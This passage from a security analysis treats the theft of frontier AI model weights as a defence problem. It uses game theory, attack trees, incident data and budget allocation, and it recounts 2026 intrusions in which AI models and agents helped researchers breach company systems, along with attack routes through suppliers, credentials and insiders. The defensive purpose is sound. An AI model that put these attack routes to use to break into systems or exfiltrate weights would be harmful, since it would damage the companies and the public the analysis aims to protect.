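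With a weakest link, such as a copy of the weights at each company, neither company gains from making more effort than the other. The supplier won't go beyond 1.61 units, so the lab stops there too, and the probability of theft is 20 percent, the best they can do separately. Any lower level of effort is also stable, including none, because an owner who expects the other to do little has no reason to do more. At the joint optimum, the probability of theft is 2/15, or 13.3 percent. This is higher than at the total-effort optimum because each improvement requires more effort at both companies.

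In a best-shot defence, such as a barrier that either the lab or the supplier could build to protect both, only one of them should build it. Varian chooses the one with the higher ratio of benefit to cost, here the lab, which gives a 10 percent risk. With these numbers there is a second stable outcome, in which the supplier builds the barrier alone and the risk is 20 percent. The lab's payoff is then 8, and would fall to 6.7 if it built its own, stronger barrier.

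| Defence | Probability of theft when each owner decides alone | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10% | 6.7% |
| Weakest link | 20% at best | 13.3% |
| Best shot | 10% or 20% | 6.7% |

The order of decisions can matter as well. If one owner chooses first and the other can see the choice, the lower weakest-link outcomes disappear and the risk is 20 percent, because the first owner knows that the other will match it, up to a point. A visible commitment is therefore worth making. With total effort, choosing first can do harm. If the lab chooses first here, it does best by doing nothing and leaving the supplier to bring the risk down to 20 percent.

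A lab can easily solve most of these problems when they involve its own teams or suppliers. Management can order two teams to meet the same standard, and it can pay for a supplier's extra security. In the weakest-link example, moving from 1.61 units each to the optimum of 2.01 leaves the supplier 0.07 worse off and the lab 0.26 better off, so the lab could compensate the supplier and still gain.

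Varian's model is more useful for predicting the direction of these effects than their size. It assumes that everyone knows what effort achieves and what the others stand to lose, but no lab knows these things precisely about its suppliers.

### Insurance and the weakest target

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang extended Varian's games from two players to any number and let players spend money on self-insurance as well as protection. Protection, such as a firewall, makes a successful attack less likely, while self-insurance, such as a backup, reduces the loss if an attack succeeds.

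With a weakest-link defence, a player who doubts the others can stop investing in protection and buy self-insurance, such as backups, instead. Even small doubts matter in a large group. If each of 50 players has a 2 percent chance of dropping out, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that the slightest rumour of a defection can make everyone switch from protection to self-insurance.

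Self-insurance is hardly an option for model weights, since a backup doesn't undo a theft. It makes more sense for agent infrastructure, where backups, short-lived credentials and quick recovery all reduce the damage from a successful attack.

The other change is a new game, the weakest target, in which the attacker attacks the least protected player and leaves everyone else unharmed. In a weakest-link game, one player's failure hurts them all. In the simplest version of the weakest-target game, where the attack always succeeds, no fixed set of choices is stable, because each player wants to be slightly better protected than the worst, and the least protected player wants to overtake the others.

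In the resulting race, the players together spent more on protection than was best for the group, for almost all the values that Grossklags and colleagues considered. A planner in charge of all the players would leave one unprotected as a decoy and have the rest do the bare minimum. In practice the decoy could be a honeypot, a computer set up for attackers to break into, which also lets defenders watch how the attackers work.

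In a second version, the attack on the weakest player can fail if that player has invested in protection. Full protection by everyone can then be stable, if protection costs no more than self-insurance.

### Labs with comparable models

Rival labs are in a weakest-target game and a weakest-link game at once. If several labs have models of similar ability and a thief wants any one of them, the thief will prefer the lab that is easiest to rob. For the labs' own losses, this is a weakest-target game, and a lab can protect itself by being a little more secure than its rivals. It is a weakest-link game for anyone the thief might harm with the model, because it makes no difference to them which lab the model came from.

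In an invented example, three labs have a 2, 2 and 20 percent chance of having a model stolen over some period. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 23 percent. Halving the risk at one of the secure labs lowers this to 22 percent, while halving it at the insecure lab lowers it to 14 percent. A secure lab that wanted to reduce the danger to the public might therefore do more good by helping the insecure lab than by improving its own defences.

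This reasoning gets weaker the more the labs' models differ. A thief who wants the best model available will accept a harder target. A state that can run many operations a year may attack every lab, in which case being slightly more secure than the others doesn't protect a lab.

Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models a collective-action problem, in which one company's measures are worth much less to society if the rest of the field does not adopt them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's recommendation of "Security level 4" for models that could automate AI research, with the condition that the whole field must adopt it.

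Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also lists several grounds on which the company can judge its security adequate, including that it has applied the recommended level or that its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. Matching is sensible for one company in a weakest-link game, where effort beyond the others' is largely wasted. But if every company used this test, any common level of security would pass, even a low one.

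Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains a change in the company's commitments as a response to a collective-action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for the whole industry once models pass certain thresholds, such as being able to replace the few experts who could design new biological weapons, but Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company's previous policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments.

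The weakest-link model gives this position some support, since one lab's extra effort does little for society if an equally capable model is easy to steal elsewhere. It gives less support to waiting, because each lab still has its own losses to consider and a visible commitment by one can bring the others up to its level. Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Such conditional promises suit a weakest-link problem well, because the lab gives up little if the others refuse, and the others have a reason to agree.

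Some developers publicly commit to securing their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while others have made no public security commitments.

### Liability, minimum standards and audits

Varian shows that the right legal remedy depends on the kind of defence. For total effort, it is a fine equal to everyone else's losses, imposed on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. In the example, a fine of 5 would make the lab act as though it had 15 at stake, and the risk would fall to the optimum of 6.7 percent. The law could instead make the lab pay the 5 to the supplier as compensation. The supplier would then have no reason to make any effort, but the optimum requires none from it.

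With a weakest link, the same compensation would undermine the defence, because the supplier's lack of effort would set the level for both. Varian proposes a negligence rule, under which a court or regulator sets a standard of due care and an owner is liable only if it falls short. If the standard in the example is 2.01 units, a supplier that stops at 1.61 risks paying for the lab's loss of 10, so it does better to comply. The standard also gives everyone the same level to aim at, which helps when many levels would be stable.

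The legislative findings of California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), use similar language, stating that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". The binding part of the law requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify a security level or any control that a developer must have.

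A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can pursue. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation would cost even the smallest of them at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Varian's fine would equal everyone else's losses, which could be far greater than California's penalty if a frontier model were stolen. California also penalizes breaking the rules rather than losing the weights, so a lab that followed a modest framework and still had its weights stolen would owe nothing under this provision.

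The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026, repeats California's wording on weights almost exactly and adds an audit. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act requires independent audits. Otherwise, the three states' core requirements are substantially the same, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

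The Illinois auditor compares a lab with the lab's own framework. This makes it harder for the lab to promise one thing and do another, but does not require it to promise much. A developer that honestly describes its modest security could pass, and so could one that aims for SL4 and reaches it.

Publishing the frameworks and audit results could still help. In Varian's model, owners who can see each other's efforts avoid the worst weakest-link outcomes, which in the example keeps the risk of theft at 20 percent rather than higher. Lowering the risk to 13.3 percent takes a standard that binds the less motivated owner. It is uncertain how much rivals would see, since both laws let developers redact details to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity.

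A minimum standard would fit the weakest-link problem better than any provision in the two laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that a federal law let agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. Such a standard would have to be high enough to hinder capable attackers and cover every lab with a comparable model. The state laws may not cover them all, because their framework rules exempt companies below the revenue threshold, however capable their models are. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future. If the standard covered only American labs, thieves could still target labs abroad.

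Both laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, or leads to one of the catastrophes that the laws define, so a lab need not report a theft that has not yet harmed anyone.

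## Estimating the numbers from incidents and studies of controls

The leaf values so far are invented, and a lab has to replace them with its own estimates. There are no known thefts of frontier weights to count, but the lab can draw on expert judgement, tests of its own defences, intrusions that did not reach the weights, and data from other industries.

### What a clean record implies

A short calculation shows how little the absence of known thefts proves. Suppose five labs have each held frontier weights for three years, which makes 15 lab-years. If each lab's yearly chance of losing its weights is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of no theft at all is

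(1 − p)¹⁵

This falls to 5 percent when *p* is 18 percent, so by the usual statistical standard the clean record rules out only yearly risks above 18 percent.

Hidden thefts weaken the evidence further. If only half of all thefts came to light, the limit would rise to 36 percent. If only one in ten did, the evidence would set no upper limit, because even if every lab lost its weights every year, there would be a 21 percent chance that no theft would have come to light.

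### Ranges instead of single numbers

A range is better than a single figure for the cost of "reach the weight store", because a single figure hides how little is known about it. An estimator can choose low and high values that they are 90 percent sure contain the true cost. It often helps to estimate people, days and daily cost separately, since a security engineer can picture "two people for three weeks" more easily than "$45,000".

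People tend to make their ranges too narrow. A lab can check for this by asking its experts questions with known answers, such as how long an earlier penetration test took. If someone gives 90 percent ranges for twenty such questions, about eighteen should contain the right answer. Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Experts should answer separately before discussing their estimates, or the most senior person's number is likely to influence the others' answers.

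Averaging experts' estimates can hide disagreement. If half the experts think an attack step costs $20,000 and half think it costs $2 million, the average is about $1 million, which none of them believes. The lab should calculate the attack tree with both values and see whether its decision changes.

Using averages also makes a lab look safer than it is. Suppose each of two routes independently costs the attacker either $100,000 or $500,000, with equal chances. Each costs $300,000 on average, so a tree of averages gives $300,000 at the root. But an attacker who can find out the true costs will pay $100,000 unless both routes are expensive, which happens a quarter of the time. The average cost of the cheaper route is therefore $200,000. The error grows with the number of routes and the uncertainty in their costs.

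A red team, a group hired to attack the lab as a real intruder would, can supply some of the numbers directly. The lab should record whether the attack worked, how many person-days each step took, and what the tools cost. If three people spend 40 days on a step and give up, the step probably takes more than 120 person-days of that team's work. Ten failures in ten independent attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent.

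Red teams don't bribe engineers or threaten their families, so their exercises reveal little about the cost of recruiting an insider. A red team's costs may also be lower than a real attacker's if the team starts with knowledge that an outsider would have to acquire, or higher if it works under rules that a criminal would ignore.

### Intrusions at AI companies

The best-documented intrusion began in a help forum run by OpenAI. Three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security start-up, started it on 23 July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (2026) dates the events to June.

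Two basic controls failed. The first was patching. The forum ran on software from Discourse, which used an image-processing component with a known flaw. Deutscher reports that the component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse had not adopted the fix. The second was least privilege in single sign-on, the system that lets one login open several services. Once the researchers controlled the forum, they could get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there, including OpenAI employees. One employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was connected to the company's private code repository.

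Hacktron says it took less than 72 hours to get from first discovery to repository access (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*). The researchers spent under $3,000 on AI use (Kanchwala, 2026, *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*). As proof, they had the employee's coding agent propose one harmless change to the code, and they stopped without examining the source code. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*) and paid a $6,500 bounty.

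The $3,000 attack cost leaves out the researchers' time. At an assumed $1,500 per person-day, three people working for three days would cost $13,500, bringing the total to $16,500. The 72 hours also exclude any searching before the discovery. A month of fruitless work by the same team, at 20 working days each, would add $90,000. A fair range for this kind of foothold is therefore about $17,000 to $107,000. Even the upper figure is about a ninth of the $1 million that RAND allows for one operation by a criminal syndicate.

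In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, another security start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software for sales, HR and IT. Cathedral says this took less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. The failed control was the management of suppliers' software and its access to company data. Neither company has named the products or the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cause was a missing patch, a bad setting or an undiscovered flaw.

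Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems but said that Cathedral did not reach customer conversations, source code or model weights. It said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026) reports that the intrusion also exposed some customers' contact and account details.

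Anthropic said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). If so, the 12-hour figure understates the effort, because it covers only the route that worked. The account also fits the attack tree's prediction that an attacker who finds one branch difficult will try another. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connecting outside applications to company systems a huge problem for everyone, according to *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (Crónica Viva, 2026).

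The other two cases involve people and conversations more than software. On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, physical security and protections against insiders failed. Until a court decides, the case is a reason for a lab to include an insider branch in its attack tree, but the lab should not use it to estimate that branch's cost.

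In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work and took details of the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the intruder is not believed to have obtained training data, algorithms or customer data, and that OpenAI believed the intruder was an individual with no government ties. BTW Media's *hacker breaches openai steals internal ai technology details* reports that the breach did not affect the systems where OpenAI develops and stores its AI. The press accounts don't explain how the intruder got past the forum's access controls.

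None of the four cases is known to have reached model weights, but the reasons differ, and some should reassure a lab less than others. Hacktron's researchers chose to stop once they had proved their access to the repository, which held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources. Their choice is not evidence that the next step would have been hard. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because it ends before the event of interest could happen. It helps to estimate the leaf for a first foothold but leaves the values for "reach the weight store" and "move the data out" almost as uncertain as before.

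Incidents with no outside attacker can also provide evidence. OpenAI's own agents exploited a flaw in a third-party file repository weeks before they hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

### Who gets counted

Spy agencies keep their successful attacks secret, while bug hunters publish theirs because publicity helps sell their services, and criminals who demand a ransom have to tell the victim.

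Public records can greatly understate the share of intrusions carried out by states if a smaller fraction of those intrusions become known. Suppose, for example, that criminals carry out 80 of every 100 intrusions and states carry out 20. If half of the criminal intrusions but only one in twenty of the state intrusions become known, the public record will contain 40 criminal cases and one state case. States would then appear to be responsible for about 2 percent of intrusions instead of 20 percent.

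Disclosure rules also affect which attack routes appear in the public record. According to The Express Tribune, OpenAI's bounty programme did not cover the forum software that gave Hacktron its first foothold, so researchers who kept to the programme's scope had no reason to test it. Bug hunters also don't recruit insiders, so the public record probably contains too many software routes and too few that depend on bribery, coercion or physical access.

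Victims also decide what to disclose. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, partly because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data. Press reports revealed the breach the following year. Companies usually disclose a breach because it harmed customers, so they may not disclose a theft of research secrets, which can leave customers unharmed.

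### Breach statistics from other industries

Much larger samples exist outside AI. The 2025 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study covering many industries, analysed 12,195 confirmed breaches. Attackers first got in by:

- abusing stolen credentials in 22 percent of breaches;
- exploiting software flaws in 20 percent;
- phishing in 16 percent.

A third party, such as a supplier, was involved in 30 percent of the breaches, twice the previous year's share. This figure overlaps with the others, because an attacker can exploit a flaw in a supplier's software or steal a supplier's password.

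*M-Trends 2025*, from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, draws on another large dataset and has the two leading methods in the opposite order. Among the intrusions Mandiant investigated and could trace to an entry method, 33 percent began with a software flaw and 16 percent with stolen credentials. Neither Mandiant's clients nor the breaches that reach Verizon are a random sample. Together, the two studies suggest a range of 16 to 22 percent for credentials and 20 to 33 percent for software flaws. Both firms publish every year, and these shares can double in twelve months, so estimates should use the current editions.

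These percentages can't go straight into the leaves of the tree. Verizon measures the share of breaches that began with stolen credentials, while the leaf requires the chance that an attempt to steal credentials succeeds, and few datasets count attempts. If attackers tried stolen passwords a hundred times as often as software flaws and each method led to the same number of breaches, each password attempt would be a hundredth as likely to work.

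Breach shares are better for checking a finished tree. A lab whose tree attributes 2 percent of its risk to suppliers should be able to explain why it differs so much from other companies. The difference may be justified, because the typical breach is by criminals seeking money, while a theft of weights would have a different motive. In Verizon's 2025 data, espionage was a motive in 17 percent of breaches, and attackers got in through software flaws in about 70 percent of those. The espionage cases are the closer comparison for a lab worried mainly about states, although they include only breaches that were detected.

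### How well controls work

Once a lab has a value for a leaf, it needs to know how much a control would change that value. The best-known figures are for multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) compared business accounts with and without multi-factor login, using accounts that had shown suspicious activity. It estimated that multi-factor login reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent overall, and by 98.6 percent where the password had already leaked.

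The study is observational, so part of the difference may come from who uses a second factor rather than from the second factor itself. An organisation that requires one probably also removes old accounts and watches for odd behaviour. Most attacks on ordinary accounts are also automated and take little effort, and an attacker trying millions of passwords will move on to another account.

An older study by Google and two universities reported results separately for each type of attack. According to Google's *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019), a code sent by text message blocked all automated attacks and 96 percent of bulk phishing, but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's phone stopped 90 percent of targeted attacks, and none of the users who relied solely on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. A lab that expects determined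 attackers should use the figures for targeted attacks, though these predate current phishing tools.

The same control had a much smaller effect in insurance data. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Companies that used multi-factor login for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to suffer an incident than those that did not. The factor was about 5.6 for hardening, which means switching off unneeded services and unsafe default settings.

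The two results for multi-factor login are less contradictory than they look, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted companies. Suppose a company has 2,000 accounts, each with a 0.1 percent chance of compromise in a year:

| Accounts with multi-factor login | Chance that at least one account is compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| 1,900 of 2,000 | 11% |
| All 2,000 | 2% |

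The table assumes that the control removes 99 percent of the risk from each account it covers, and that accounts fail independently. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 100 uncovered accounts. A company also has ways in that no login protects, which further reduces the benefit. Stronger login would probably have done little to stop Hacktron's researchers, who started from a software flaw and took over sessions users had already opened.

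Marsh McLennan's data also have weaknesses. The companies described their own controls on forms that could affect their insurance. Companies that harden their systems probably do many other things well too, and the theft of a design or weight file may never lead to a claim. Insurers' figures are therefore more useful for comparing how well controls work against ordinary crime than for estimating the risk of espionage.

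Careful companies tend to do many things well, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one control. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because chance decides who receives the control. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran one with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system, who received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained staff failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff, and more than half of the employees clicked on at least one simulated lure. These results give labs a reason to prefer phishing-resistant login over lessons in spotting fake websites.

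There are almost no comparable studies of the sophisticated controls. Few organisations keep AI weights encrypted during use or use data diodes, and none has published data on enough attacks on these systems to calculate a rate. For these controls, the lab has to rely on engineering analysis, red-team tests and expert judgement, including RAND's estimates of which attackers each level of protection could stop.

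### How AI changes the cost of each step

Estimates of attack costs also go out of date, now mainly because of AI. Hacktron first used Claude Opus 4.8, which helped find the flaw but could not produce an attack that worked reliably against the forum software's standard setup. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, produced one overnight, Bradbury reports. An estimate based on the older model would have been wrong within a day of the new model's release.

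Real attackers have the same tools. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, as Chowdhary notes. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September 2026 report on further malicious operations the company disrupted over the previous eight months.

AI reduces the time and money needed for some attack steps far more than for others. An agent can repeatedly look for flaws, write attack code and test a hundred suppliers for a weak one at little expense. Recruiting an engineer still takes money, patience and a willingness to risk prison. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows theft by an agent as much as theft by a person.

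Suppose AI makes the software steps in the invented tree ten times cheaper and halves the cost of stealing credentials, which depends partly on deceiving people. The costs are in thousands of dollars:

| Leaf | Earlier estimate | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steal staff credentials | 50 | 25 |
| Compromise a supplier | 600 | 60 |
| Reach the weight store | 200 | 20 |
| Move the data out | 250 | 250 |
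| Recruit someone with access | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The remote route falls from 500 to 295 and the supplier route from 1,050 to 330, while the insider route stays at 1,750. The supplier route used to cost more than twice as much as the remote route and now costs only 12 percent more. Moving the data out rises from half of the cheapest route's cost to 85 percent. This assumes that AI can't get around the limit on moving data out. If the limit is a software setting that a stolen administrator account can change, the cost of this step would fall too.

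AI also helps defenders, since the same tools can find a flaw before an attacker does. The benefit depends on how fast fixes reach every machine, and Hacktron first got in through a flaw that already had a fix.

Each estimate in the tree should include its date and the AI models the estimators had in mind. A lab that trains frontier models is in a good position to keep these estimates current, because its red team can try the software steps with a new model before anyone else has it.

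### Finding the estimates that matter

A lab doesn't need to know every number well. It can change one leaf at a time and see how wrong the estimate would have to be before a different route became the cheapest. With the original invented costs, again in thousands of dollars, the results are:

| Leaf | Estimate | Another route becomes cheapest if the true cost is |
|---|---|---|
| Steal staff credentials | 50 | above 600 |
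| Compromise a supplier | 600 | below 50 |
| Reach the weight store | 200 | above 1,450 |
| Recruit someone with access | 1,500 | below 250 |
| Move the data out | 250 | no value |

An error in the estimated cost of moving the data out can't change the order of the routes, because they all include that step. The supplier route would become the cheapest if compromising a supplier cost less than $50,000, which is a twelfth of the estimate. That margin might have seemed safe enough before 2026. On the assumptions above, however, Hacktron's foothold through a supplier's software cost between $17,000 and $107,000, and the lower part of that range is under the $50,000 threshold.

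Changing one leaf at a time misses cases where several estimates are wrong at once. The lab can cover these by giving every leaf a 90 percent range and drawing thousands of random values from the ranges. Suppose the remote route, stealing credentials, costs between $10,000 and $250,000, and compromising a supplier costs between $60,000 and $6 million. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the supplier route is cheaper in 7 percent of draws. If the lab responds to the 2026 cases by lowering the supplier range to between $10,000 and $1 million, the figure rises to 34 percent. The remote route is still probably cheaper, but a lab that ignored suppliers would now have about a one in three chance of overlooking a cheaper way in.

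The answer changes if the lab wants to know the chance of theft instead of the cheapest route. With the earlier probabilities, raising the chance of compromising a supplier from 10 to 50 percent increases the overall chance of theft from 6.2 to 7.7 percent. Raising the chance of getting the data out from 40 to 80 percent doubles it, to 12.4 percent. The lab should therefore start by testing whether anyone would notice terabytes leaving if it wants to estimate how likely it is to lose the weights. It should start with its suppliers if it wants to know which entrance an attacker will choose.

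## Spending a fixed budget across the tree

Once the tree has estimates in it, a lab can use it to compare ways of spending money. The procedure is a loop:

1. Find the binding route, the one that is cheapest for the attacker.
2. List and price the controls that would make a step on that route harder. Include controls on the next-cheapest routes, since one of those will bind next.
3. Recalculate the tree for every combination of controls that the budget allows.
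4. Buy the combination that gives the best result.
5. Enter the new values, find the new binding route, and start again.

A control's price should include the staff time it takes up. If a stricter login takes each of 1,000 employees two minutes a day, and an hour of their time costs $150, the delay costs $1.15 million over 230 working days. That is more than the price of strong login in the example below.

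### Three million dollars on the invented tree

In the invented tree, the cheapest route costs the attacker $500,000. Suppose the lab has $3 million and can choose from four controls, with invented prices and effects:

| Control | Price to the lab | Effect on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strong login | $1 million | Stealing credentials costs $500,000 more |
| Supplier programme | $1.5 million | Compromising a supplier costs $1 million more |
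| Egress limit | $2 million | Moving the data out costs $1 million more |
| Insider programme | $3 million | Recruiting someone costs $3.5 million more |

Four controls make sixteen combinations, and the lab can afford seven of them, counting the choice to buy nothing. The attacker's costs are in thousands of dollars:

| Controls bought | Price | Remote | Supplier | Insider | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
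| None | $0 | 500 | 1,050 | 1,750 | 500 |
| Login | $1 million | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,750 | 1,000 |
| Supplier | $1.5 million | 500 | 2,050 | 1,750 | 500 |
| Egress | $2 million | 1,500 | 2,050 | 2,750 | 1,500 |
| Login and supplier | $2.5 million | 1,000 | 2,050 | 1,750 | 1,000 |
| Insider | $3 million | 500 | 1,050 | 5,250 | 500 |
| Login and egress | $3 million | 2,000 | 2,050 | 2,750 | 2,000 |

Strong login and the egress limit together make the theft four times as expensive. The insider programme uses up the same budget but doesn't make the theft any more expensive, because the thief still has a $500,000 route that doesn't involve recruiting anyone.

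The best purchase for a small budget isn't always part of the best purchase for a larger one. The lab should buy login if it has $1 million, but the egress limit if it has $2 million. If it buys login this year and receives another $1 million next year, it can't afford any of the other three controls, so the attacker's cost stays at $1 million. If it had saved the first million, it could have bought the egress limit and raised the attacker's cost to $1.5 million, but it would have gone a year with no new protection.

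*Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (2019) describes an algorithm whose plans also changed with the budget. With very little money, it chose to patch only the web server that carried the most risk. Larger budgets added controls meant to block attacks at an early step. The larger plans also included several controls against the same flaw, such as antivirus software on a server that was already patched. A second control helps if the first one fails, but a lab should check that the money wouldn't reduce risk more on another attack route.

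Testing controls one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the lab has already bought the login control, so that the remote route costs an attacker $1,000,000 and the supplier route $1,050,000. Further work on login would add $500,000 to the cost of stealing credentials on the remote route. Alone, that work would raise the cost of the cheapest route by only $50,000, because the supplier route would then be the cheapest. The supplier programme alone would add nothing, because the remote route would still be the cheapest. Together they would add $500,000, yet a lab that tested each one separately would probably reject both.

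Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) automate this kind of test in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*. For each defence budget, their method finds the highest cost the defender can force on the attacker. In one example, the attacker can choose between attacks costing 5 and 10. Blocking the cheaper attack costs the defender 4 and raises the attacker's cost to 10, while blocking both costs 12. A defender who spends 8 to block only the more expensive attack leaves the attacker's cost at 5, which is the same mistake as buying the insider programme.

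In the invented tree, each of the first three million dollars the lab spends raises the attacker's cost by $500,000, but spending more on the listed controls doesn't raise it further. Buying all four would cost $7.5 million and still leave the attacker's cost at $2 million, because neither of the remaining two affects the remote route. To raise that cost, the lab would need a new control. One that added $500,000 to the cost of reaching the weight store would raise the attacker's cost to $2.5 million, because the remote and supplier routes share that step.

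Each additional control doubles the number of combinations, so twenty controls make more than a million. Software can handle many such cases. Copae and colleagues tested their algorithms on random trees with up to 325 nodes, using decision diagrams for trees in which branches share a step. The review *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems* (2023) describes OSEAD, a free program that selects countermeasures on an attack-defence tree within a budget.

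The theft now costs $2 million, twice the budget that RAND assigns to a criminal syndicate. The egress limit alone would have put it out of the syndicate's reach. A state operation with $10 million can still afford every route, so against that attacker the lab needs to know how likely the theft is to succeed.

### The same controls judged by probability

Suppose strong login cuts the chance of stealing credentials from 0.5 to 0.1, and the egress limit cuts the chance of moving the data out from 0.4 to 0.1. The supplier and insider programmes each halve the chance of the step they address, to 0.05 for compromising a supplier and 0.025 for recruiting someone. Counting each shared leaf once, as before, gives:

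| Controls bought | Price | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 6.2% |
| Login | $1 million | 3.4% |
| Supplier | $1.5 million | 6.0% |
| Egress | $2 million | 1.5% |
| Login and supplier | $2.5 million | 3.1% |
| Insider | $3 million | 5.3% |
| Login and egress | $3 million | 0.9% |

Login and the egress limit are again the best purchase, but their benefits overlap. Login removes 2.7 percentage points of risk if the lab buys it alone, but only 0.7 points once the egress limit is in place. In both cases, it removes 44 percent of the remaining risk.

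In the probability calculation, the insider programme prevents about one theft in seven, although it had no effect on the attacker's lowest cost. The cost calculation assumes an attacker who knows every route and takes the cheapest, so making any other route more expensive changes nothing. The probability calculation assumes that attackers try all the routes, with fixed odds on each, so making any route harder prevents some thefts. Assuming fixed odds probably overstates the programme's value, because an attacker who gives up on bribing an engineer may try harder to steal credentials instead.

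The insider programme looks better after the first purchase. With login and the egress limit in place, it would cut the remaining risk from 0.86 to 0.62 percent, while the supplier programme would cut it only to 0.78 percent. The insider programme costs twice as much, but it now removes more risk per dollar.

An employee who already has access can still steal the weights for $250,000, whether the lab buys the login control or a programme aimed at recruitment. The egress limit raises that cost to $1,250,000. It is also the only one of the four controls that helps against all three kinds of attacker, which is a good reason to buy it even if some of the estimates are doubtful.

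### Attackers who choose where to strike

Real attackers often can't see which route is cheapest. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) models this as a game. The attacker needs to take only one target, so the defender must hold them all. Both sides commit their forces at the same time, and whoever commits more to a target wins it.

In every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), the attacker strikes at most one target and picks it at random. If the choice were predictable, the defender could concentrate on that target. The defender can't limit itself to one target, because the attacker might pick any target it neglects.

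The defender's average gain therefore depends heavily on the number of targets. Suppose holding all the targets is worth 100 to the defender and taking one is worth 10 to the attacker. With five targets, the defender comes out 50 ahead on average after paying for the defence. With ten, the defender's average gain is zero. With twenty, the defender leaves everything undefended half the time, because a full defence costs too much to mount every time. A lab shouldn't copy that last strategy, since the model counts only the defender's own losses. But the model does give a lab a reason to reduce the number of places where it keeps weights before paying to guard each one.

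Backups reduce exposure in this model. If the attacker has to beat two targets to get through, the pair counts as half a target.

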